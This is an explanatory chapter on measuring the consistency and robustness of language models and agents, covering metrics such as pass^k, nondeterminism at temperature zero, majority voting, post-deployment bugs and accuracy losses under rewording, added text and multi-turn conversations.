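*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as the average similarity between pairs of outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whoever measures it must choose what counts as similar. If two replies are similar when they reach the same decision, the refund agent that approved a request three times and denied it twice has a consistency of 0.4, because four of the ten possible pairs agree. If only identical text counted, the score would probably be 0, because an agent rarely repeats a reply word for word.

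They also compare the sequence of steps an agent takes. Suppose an agent looks up the booking, checks the customer's identity, reads the policy and pays the refund, but on another run it reads the policy before checking the customer's identity. Both runs have the same actions and outcome, but in a different order. One way to measure the difference is to count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5. Raj and colleagues suggest giving more weight to differences near the end of a run, because an agent can reasonably vary its steps while it is still gathering information, but variation just before it pays the refund is more worrying.

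### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Sampling causes much of the variation between runs, but some remains even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this remaining variation to the way computers add numbers.

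Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. In one experiment, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, although their exact sum is zero.

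The calculations that produce a model's output rarely depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. He therefore rejects the popular explanation that the order varies because a GPU splits the work among many cores that finish at unpredictable times.

The order of addition depends instead on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests in groups called batches. When a batch is large, the software can give each sum to a single core, which adds the terms in sequence. When a batch is small, that would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. A customer's request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally likely,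 that can change which one has the higher probability. The model then computes every later probability from a different text, and the two replies can diverge further.

Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city, so texts that differ in wording can still give the same answer.

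The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the usual software might divide a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of parts when the load changes. Horace He's version always cuts the sum into parts of a fixed size, such as three of 256 and a remainder of 232. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

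The fix also made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. He attributes much of the slowdown to code that nobody had yet optimised.

Whoever runs the server has to apply the fix, and it only makes identical requests give identical text on the same hardware and software. That text can still be wrong. For example, if the most likely reply to a refund request is wrong, every customer who sends that request in the same words gets the wrong reply. Some models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, have no temperature setting.

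### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated attempts at a task with two easily confused figures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in a test, and they are equal when k is 1.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both score 60% on an ordinary test. B's chance of solving a task on all five of five attempts (pass^5) is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and its chance of solving it at least once in five (pass@5) is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

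| Attempts (k) | A: pass^k | B: pass^k | A: pass@k | B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 5 | 60% | 8% | 60% | 99% |

A company that repeats the same tasks every month would prefer A, because after a few trial runs it could automate the 60 tasks that A solves and give the other 40 to its staff. With B, it would find no task it could safely automate. A programmer whose software tests can recognise a working program would prefer B, because five attempts almost always include a good one. For a customer with one random request and one attempt, the two agents are equally good. A low pass^k therefore means that the company cannot count on the next customer with the same request getting the same correct treatment as the last, though most customers may still get a correct result.

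Two runs of a test can have the same score even when many individual results change. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks. In one of the test's modes, the model scored 52.5% both times, but the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks. That is about 48 tasks, of which 24 went from success to failure and 24 from failure to success.

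### From τ-bench to current agents

pass@k comes from research on code generation. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k because customer service needs an agent that succeeds every time. Their benchmark gives an agent a company's database, tools and written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent succeeds if it records the return of the bottle and nothing else, and mentions the savings from both options, $54.04 and $41.64.

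The simulated customer's wording varies between runs while the goal stays the same. To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

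OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore somewhere between agent A and agent B, solving some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

Later versions of the benchmark are harder. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, notes that τ³-bench added voice conversations and a banking domain. In the banking domain, the agent has to find the policy itself. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), leading models score around 25% there on a single attempt in published results, and the best reach only about 40% even with the relevant documents in the prompt. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and finds that the strongest agents solve only about a third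 of the tasks in all three attempts.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of agents A and B. It tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to a program, and ran each model 20 times on each task. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
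|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, score only a point apart when given one attempt at each task. But Astra's results were more consistent over repeated attempts. It solved 231 tasks every time, more than three times as many as Kimi, and failed 147 every time, compared with 31 for Kimi.

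Some of this variation comes from the test itself. Li and colleagues count server errors as failures, and the model that plays the customer sometimes invents facts. Their automatic check flagged about 6% of the customer model's follow-up messages as unsupported, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they examined. These faults might explain some near misses, but the gap between Astra and Kimi looks too large to be due to them.

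Newer models have the same problem in other kinds of work. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, gave eleven models 45 audit documents to complete, eight times each. To pass, a document had to meet every applicable criterion, about ten on average. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt, but passed only 20 of the 45 documents (44%) on all eight. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 66% of the time on a single attempt, but only 14 documents (31%) on all eight. Huang and colleagues conclude that a professional still has to review the work. There may be time for that review, because the models take minutes to complete documents that the project's auditors estimated would take a human auditor two to twelve hours.

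In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of 25 banking tasks, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once in eight attempts but passed no task all eight times. With only 25 tasks, this is weak evidence about Gemini models in general. Still, a bank that had tried each task once could easily have overestimated what the model could do unsupervised.

### Consistently wrong, and usefully varied

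A system can fail consistently. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, so its outcomes hardly varied. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in analytical work with several stages, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task in the group labelled "divert". The paper reports that the failures recur when agents repeat the same tasks, so running them again helps little.

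Some consistency measures reward consistent failure. The pairwise measure of Raj and colleagues gives a perfect score to an agent that always makes the same mistake. *SEATauBench* divides pass^k by the success rate on one attempt, so an agent that always solves one task and always fails the other 99 also gets a perfect score. pass^k on its own counts only successes, so it doesn't reward consistent failure. But a low pass^k can come from either inconsistency or inability, so assessors need to report it next to the success rate on one attempt.

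Consistent failures are easier to find and repair than occasional ones. One test question can reveal a rule that a chatbot always gets wrong, whereas a mistake it makes once in 50 conversations may go unnoticed for months. Until someone finds the consistent mistake, though, it affects every customer who asks about that rule.

People also want variety in some work. Someone who asks for ten product names wants ten different names, and a mathematician may want a thousand different attempts at a proof if a computer can check them. Kimi-K3 would be a better choice than Astra for such a search, since it found a solution to 476 of the 507 tasks and Astra found one to only 360. Users can want both variety and consistency, provided they are clear about what has to stay the same. For example, the ten product names should differ, but none should use a competitor's trademark.

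Picking the good attempt from a varied set requires a way to recognise it. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts and found that 81% had ended normally after the agent changed something in the database, so they would have looked like finished jobs to a customer. The researchers could also restore the database before each attempt, which an airline cannot do after an agent has paid a refund to the wrong person.

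### What majority voting fixes

When no checker is available, a common substitute is to run the same question several times and return the most frequent answer. This works if the errors are scattered and the right answer is the most common one. Suppose agent B answers yes-or-no questions and has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The majority answer from five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time, and the majority answer from 25 is right about 85% of the time.

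Voting does not help agent A, which gives the same wrong answer every time to 40 of the 100 questions. It can also lower accuracy if a model is usually wrong. When a model is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a vote over five attempts reduces its chance of being right to 32%. The attempts also need to be independent, because five that rely on the same outdated policy page will tend to agree on the outdated rule.

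The method takes several times as much computation as a single attempt, and it suits short answers better than long reports because long reports seldom match exactly. An agent also has to hold the vote before it acts, because if it acts on each attempt, it might pay the refund five times.

Even when voting improves each answer, the answers may contradict one another. Suppose a refund is due if and only if the ticket is refundable and the customer claimed in time. A model answers three questions on each of three runs.

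| | Is the ticket refundable? | Was the claim in time? | Is a refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each run is logically consistent, but taking the majority answer to each question separately produces a set of answers that contradicts the rule.

### Contradictions between answers

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) measures how often a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Its 390 case files each contain a set of facts and rules and several related questions. For each question, the model has to decide whether the facts prove a statement, disprove it or do neither. A set of answers is consistent if the facts and all the answers could be true at once.

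To reduce contradictions, the language model translates each answer into a logical formula. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true, then tests the new formula together with the facts and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver identifies the answers involved and the model revises one of them, preferably the newest. This raised the share of consistent sets from 56% to 94%.

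A model could get a perfect consistency score by answering "unknown" to everything, because those answers wouldn't contradict each other. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so this doesn't explain the gain. But the accuracy of individual answers changed little, and was sometimes slightly lower than when the model simply reasoned step by step. The solver makes the answers compatible, but they can still be wrong. It also relies on the model's own translations, and a mistranslated answer could hide a contradiction. The experiments used open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since overtaken.

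A simpler test is to present the same piece of logic in different forms. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. In one family, the first version states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. The two rules are logically equivalent, so the answer should still be yes. A third version keeps the original rule but asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

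OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. Some drop was inevitable because this measure requires answers to be correct as well as matching. But if errors had been independent and equally likely on every version, about 95% of the families would still have been fully right. The model had trouble mostly with the logic rather than ordinary rewording. It succeeded in 72.4% of cases with contrapositives, compared with 98.7% with sentences in the passive voice. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI designed for step-by-step reasoning, got 96.9% of the families fully right.

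More reasoning did not always help. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 60.3% to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, because a large gain on nested negations offset a drop from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those questions, and Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong. Some may be defensible if the questions infer "some" from "all". In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" can be true even if no unicorns exist, so it does not follow that some unicorns are white.

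### Changes after deployment

A customer can test a model thoroughly and still get worse results months later without changing anything. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a series of poor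 replies while others noticed nothing.

Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The last bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The fault appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

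Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Users' reports were confusing because the symptoms differed between platforms.

Ordinary variation between runs makes a small decline in quality hard to detect. Suppose a customer sends 100 test requests a day and a bug affects 0.8% of requests at random. On 45% of days, the bug would affect none of the 100 requests. On the other days, it would usually affect one, and the reply would look much like the occasional bad answer the customer was already used to. If the bug affected 16% of requests, the problem would be obvious, but by then many users would have noticed it too.

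Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Customers can also regularly repeat a fixed set of their own requests. This would work better if providers adopted the fix from Thinking Machines, because a different reply to the same request at a temperature of zero would then indicate that something in the system had changed. Someone would still have to check whether the new reply was worse.

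## Results that change when the wording or surroundings change

Customers rarely send a request in the exact words a developer tested. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B several versions of a school arithmetic problem about buying 4 apples at $3 each and 2 oranges at $5 each. The model got the right total, $22, when the problem was a short story about John's trip to a store. It got the total wrong when the problem was about a grower selling the same quantities of fruit at the same prices at a farmers' market.

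A perturbation is a change to the input or surroundings that should not change what counts as a correct result. Robustness is the ability to keep performing under such changes. NIST uses a broader definition from ISO/IEC, in which a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people. An agent that receives a kind of claim it cannot handle should therefore pass it to an employee instead of guessing.

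### Kinds of perturbation

The refund agent could meet all of these in an ordinary week.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | A customer writes "I'd like my money back for this ticket" instead of "Please refund my ticket" |
| Irrelevant added text | A customer pastes in a long email exchange about a hotel before asking for the refund |
| Changed format or tool interface | The booking database renames the field "fare class" to "ticket type" |
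| Failed tool | The booking search times out once, then works |
| Another language | The same claim arrives in Polish |
| Information spread over several messages | The customer gives the booking number first, then mentions a death in the family, then the travel date |
| Unfamiliar input | The claim includes a type of death certificate that hardly appears in the model's training data |

Researchers have usually written their own code to introduce typos or odd formatting, and small differences between these programs make robustness figures from different studies hard to compare. *perturber* (2026) describes a program that applies 68 standard text changes in 11 families.

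A tool failure counts as a perturbation only if the agent can still finish the job. If a booking agent's search tool stays down all day, for example, the correct result changes, and the agent should tell the customer that it cannot check the booking.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to test than reworded ones because there is often no familiar version of the same request to compare them with. When the data in use differ from the training data, researchers call it distribution shift. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) gives the examples of medical images and of Reddit comments from different demographic groups. An assessor can compare average scores on familiar and unfamiliar data, but a lower score on the unfamiliar data might only mean that those cases are harder.

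### What the accuracy ratio misses

The usual measure of robustness is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the ratio is 0.9. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports the same information as a percentage loss, which would be 10% in this example.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after rewording, with these results.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
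|---|---|---|
| Right before | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 5 |

The model gets 80 of 100 questions right each time, so the ratio of the two scores is 1.0. But 15 answers changed from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that changed in either direction, is 30%. Reporting the two directions separately is better still, because the 15 customers who lost a correct answer are not helped by the 15 others who gained one. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) compares an average in which gains and losses cancel with one in which they do not. A large gap between the two indicates that a change helps on some questions and harms on others.

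Flips also occur between identical runs. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, two runs of an unchanged test would disagree on about 32 questions in 100 (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). So the 30 flips in the table could all have occurred without the rewording. To find out, an assessor also has to rerun the original questions.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did this for irrelevant text. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four tests. Each model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each. The researchers calculated the change in the success rate for each question, dᵢ, and averaged the changes over all N questions while ignoring their signs:

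instability = (1/N) Σ |dᵢ|.

They also calculated the average drop in the worst-affected tenth of the questions. They subtracted the estimated effect of ordinary variation between runs from both figures. The table gives some of their results for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. All figures after the first are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
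|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy ratio on MMLU-Pro is 1.00, but its success rate fell by 10 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved on average but got much worse on some questions.

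These figures probably overstate the problem for people who let a model reason before it answers, because the researchers switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible. Turning on a little reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability. At its high setting, the added text still badly hurt its performance on some questions. Calculation errors had largely disappeared at that setting, but the model sometimes solved the wrong problem. A smaller limitation is that the instability measure can miss some effects, because it averages over the ten added texts before it drops the sign. If five texts help with a question and five harm, the effects can cancel.

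Researchers ran similar tests on image classifiers in the 2010s, adding noise, blur and fog to photographs and counting the additional mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe later work on language models, including a 2023 study in which irrelevant information substantially reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems, and a 2024 study in which harmless changes to a prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Irrelevant text now reduces leading models' accuracy only slightly on average, at least when the text is meaningless. Distractions that a search program designs for a particular question still reduce it much more.

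### Rewording

Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. One language model wrote new versions of every problem, and another discarded those that seemed to change the answer, leaving about 20 per problem. The tested models answered at a temperature of zero to limit random variation.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, got 93.4% of the original GSM8K mathematics problems right. When it was tested on different versions of each problem, it got every version right for only 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version right for 99.2%.

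The 38.2% figure depends heavily on how many rewordings the researchers try. If each problem has 20 rewordings and the outcomes are independent, a 4.4% chance of failing each one is enough to lower the score from 93.4% to 38%. Failures probably cluster on certain problems, in which case the average failure rate per rewording is higher than 4.4%. Either way, when a student asks Phi-4 one question in one wording, the chance of a right answer is much higher than 38%.

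Some rewordings caused far more errors than others. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of the correct answers wrong, while adding blank space made 11.7% wrong. The most harmful kinds of rewording were largely the same across models. A model's confidence only partly predicted which answers would stay correct, since 18.5% of the correct answers in the most confident group still became wrong.

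These models have between 7 and 34 billion parameters and are well behind the leading ones. *Brittlebench* (2026) included a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found that word-level changes and added context reduced its accuracy about as much as that of open models. According to *perturber*, which summarises the results, accuracy fell by up to 12%, and a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. A buyer who compares two similar models on only one wording of a test may therefore pick the wrong one.

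Researchers disagree about which changes do the most harm. In *Brittlebench*, surface changes to the text did the most, while paraphrases written by a language model were comparatively harmless and occasionally helped. In 2024, *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* had found that paraphrases caused larger drops in performance than superficial edits. Perhaps current models handle paraphrases from other language models well because they have seen so much similar text. Human rewording may be harder for them. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems that look up documents for some questions, and found that human rewrites lowered accuracy in all three repeated runs, by more than the variation between runs.

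### Formats, instruction order and languages

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on business tasks. They used 420 synthetic IT problems, such as a security setting that blocks file syncing, to create requests for four tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a chat, answering a question from documents, and extracting details to fill in a form. They then changed one thing at a time and compared each model's new replies with its original ones.

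Their score is 1 minus the product of two proportions: the share of replies whose content changed noticeably, and the share of those changed replies whose quality also changed. If 50 of 100 replies change in content and 15 of those 50 also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 on a scale of 100. Improvements in quality lower the score as much as declines do, so the measure avoids the blind spot of the accuracy ratio, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean worse replies.

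The researchers also sent each request twice, unchanged, to see how much the replies varied anyway. The last column of the next table is the score for identical requests minus the average score for the five changed conditions.

| Model | Identical requests | Small text edits | Instructions moved | Output format | Another language | Mixed languages | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
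| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 93.5 | 88.2 | 73.0 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 74.5 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 27.9 |
| All eleven models | 94.3 | 85.5 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 12.9 |

Moving instructions or documents to another place in the prompt did the most damage on average, more than translating the whole request. Small edits, such as changes to spelling, punctuation or tone, did the least.

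Bogavelli and colleagues emphasise that the small Ministral 3 8B scored higher overall than the much larger GPT OSS 120B, but the overall score includes requests repeated unchanged, on which Ministral was unusually steady. When something changed, Ministral's score fell slightly further from its own baseline than GPT OSS's did. This comparison is uncertain, because GPT OSS's results when instructions were moved varied widely over five runs.

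Averages also hide failures on particular formats. Ministral scored 96.3 when asked for Markdown, a simple way of marking up text, but 58.0 when asked for YAML, a format that many programs read. For a company whose software needs YAML, the second score matters much more than the average. Some of the loss in Japanese or Dutch may come from bad translations, because language models translated the support cases and chats and no person checked the results.

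Agents have more surroundings that can change. *AgentPerturb* tested ten leading models from seven companies in the same scaffold, on 25 tasks from each benchmark. Each model had twelve altered runs per task, or 300 per benchmark. Models with identical scores on the unaltered tasks degraded by very different amounts, and the most robust models in one environment were not always the most robust in another. The researchers attribute any difference between paired altered and unaltered runs to the alteration. That seems too strong for a single pair, since agents often get different results from identical requests, but averages over hundreds of runs are more trustworthy.

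### Information spread over several messages

People often explain what they want a piece at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the effect of this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of their maths problems asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

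In the conversation version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user then gives the other facts over several messages, at most one per message. If the fact about melting comes last, a model that has already answered "3 hours" has to revise that answer.

The researchers prepared about 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times in each condition. Average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was spread over a conversation than when it was given in full in one message. GPT-4.1 dropped from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths problems and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

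Splitting the instructions into pieces also reworded them, so as a control the researchers gave the models all the pieces in a single message. Performance stayed at about 95% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt. In the single-message test it had only one attempt, as Laban and colleagues explain in the version they published in 2026.

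Most of the loss came from greater variation between runs. The researchers ran each instruction ten times on each model and compared the results near the top and bottom. Results near the top fell by only about 16% in conversation, but the gap between top and bottom more than doubled, to about 50 points. With the temperature set to zero, GPT-4o's gap nearly closed when it received the whole instruction at once, but was still about 30 points in conversation.

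The simulated conversations differ from typical ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which uses a similar set-up for questions about documents, tells the simulated user that it is "inherently lazy" and should give only minimal information. Many real users are more forthcoming. But real users also change their minds or forget to mention something, while the simulated ones eventually supply every fact. When Laban and colleagues divided some instructions into only two pieces, the two models they tested still became much less reliable.

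Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Users can partly fix the problem. In the original experiment, repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored when it had all the facts from the start. The researchers recommend asking the model to summarise the requests so far, then starting a new chat with that summary.

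### Proposed causes

One explanation is that models rely on surface patterns, which are features of a text that often go with a particular answer but do not determine it. Thakur and colleagues found that reframing a problem for an artist or a farmer, or reordering its paragraphs, turned more correct answers into wrong ones than replacing the people and things in it did. The reframed problems kept every number and relation, so the models seem to have relied on how the problem was presented.

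That evidence is indirect, and nobody has identified the patterns. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model that generates rewordings likely to make another model answer wrongly. The harmful rewordings were similar to the harmless ones in length and grammatical complexity, so neither feature explains the failures. Zhang and colleagues note that their invented words had almost nothing in common with the questions. Models' known tendency to repeat words from the prompt therefore cannot fully explain why the added text changed the answers.

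Answers may change partly because the model was already unsure, so a small change in the input is enough to alter them. Zhang and colleagues found that answers changed more on questions where the model was unsure, but the relation was modest (rank correlation 0.21), and uncertainty barely predicted whether the change would help or harm.

Training on a narrow range of formats is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues tracked the open model OLMo 3 through its training, using the intermediate versions its developers publish. When the developers fine-tuned it on example answers, its accuracy changed only modestly but its instability rose substantially. Similarly, post-training raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 12B on one test from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the drop in the worst-affected tenth of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

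These results fit the idea that post-training ties a model's skills to prompts of a certain style, but a comparison of three mixtures of text used to train OLMo 3 fits it less well. Under this idea, narrower mixtures should have produced more instability, but the highest instability came from the mixture with the most even balance between question-and-answer text and maths and code.

The evidence about conversations is stronger because researchers changed the training and measured the effect. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer until it had enough information, using the answers the model itself gave to complete requests as examples. Its score in conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, so the model apparently had much of the necessary ability already. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) improved results on all four of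 its tasks by rewarding models for correct answers and for holding back when it was too early to answer. Both experiments suggest that developers can substantially reduce the problem, though neither proves that the original training caused it.

Laban and colleagues suspected that models answer too soon and then rely on their own mistakes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether models rely on their earlier mistakes, using five models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In finished conversations, they replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Over nearly 3,000 conversations, the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100.

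In some conversations, a single reply mattered a great deal. The researchers selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with a complete instruction, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of this could be luck, since they tried about six replacements per conversation, but a check on one model found that editing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation. A bad early answer therefore seems to be a serious problem in particular conversations but to explain little of the average loss.

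### When a rewording changes the meaning

All these experiments assume that the correct answer stays the same, which is hard to check. Counting changed letters or words is a poor test, because changing "refundable" to "non-refundable" reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, in which a model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and the assessor measures how far apart the two lists are. The result depends on which model does the conversion, and results vary most between models in specialised fields, where a small difference in terms can matter.

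Thakur and colleagues instead asked a language model whether someone who saw only the reworded version would reach the same answer. By this rule, "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" cannot replace "8 days". Using other models as the checker gave a similar ranking of the tested models, but no human checked the rewordings.

Some of those rewordings look doubtful because the permitted changes include removing content and adding ambiguity, either of which could easily alter the correct answer. The most harmful change, splitting a problem into smaller questions, may also alter it. One problem gives the thickness of two books, describes the thickness of two others relative to them, and asks for the total. The abridged example of the reworded version contains only questions, such as "What is the thickness of the third book?", and Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information.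 If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4's reply was correct and the test should not have counted it as an error.

Agents raise a further difficulty because they act on requests. A chatbot could give the same answer to "Can I get a refund?" and "Refund my ticket." An agent that can issue refunds should explain the rules in reply to the question and pay only in reply to the instruction. A tester who treats the two wordings as equivalent would count this correct behaviour as a lack of robustness.

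### Where natural variation ends and attack begins

NIST discusses robustness together with reliability, but lists adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail, as a security concern. The wording of an input does not always show whether someone designed it to cause a failure. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* separates natural perturbations from attacks, but one of the test collections it describes uses "attack" for changes to characters, words and sentences, the same sort of changes that careless typing produces.

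The average failure rate matters most when inputs come from ordinary customers, but the worst case matters most when an attacker chooses them. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes the refund agent pay a claim it should reject. Customers who write naturally will use such a wording in about one claim in a thousand, so the airline can estimate the loss from its usual mix of requests. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time.

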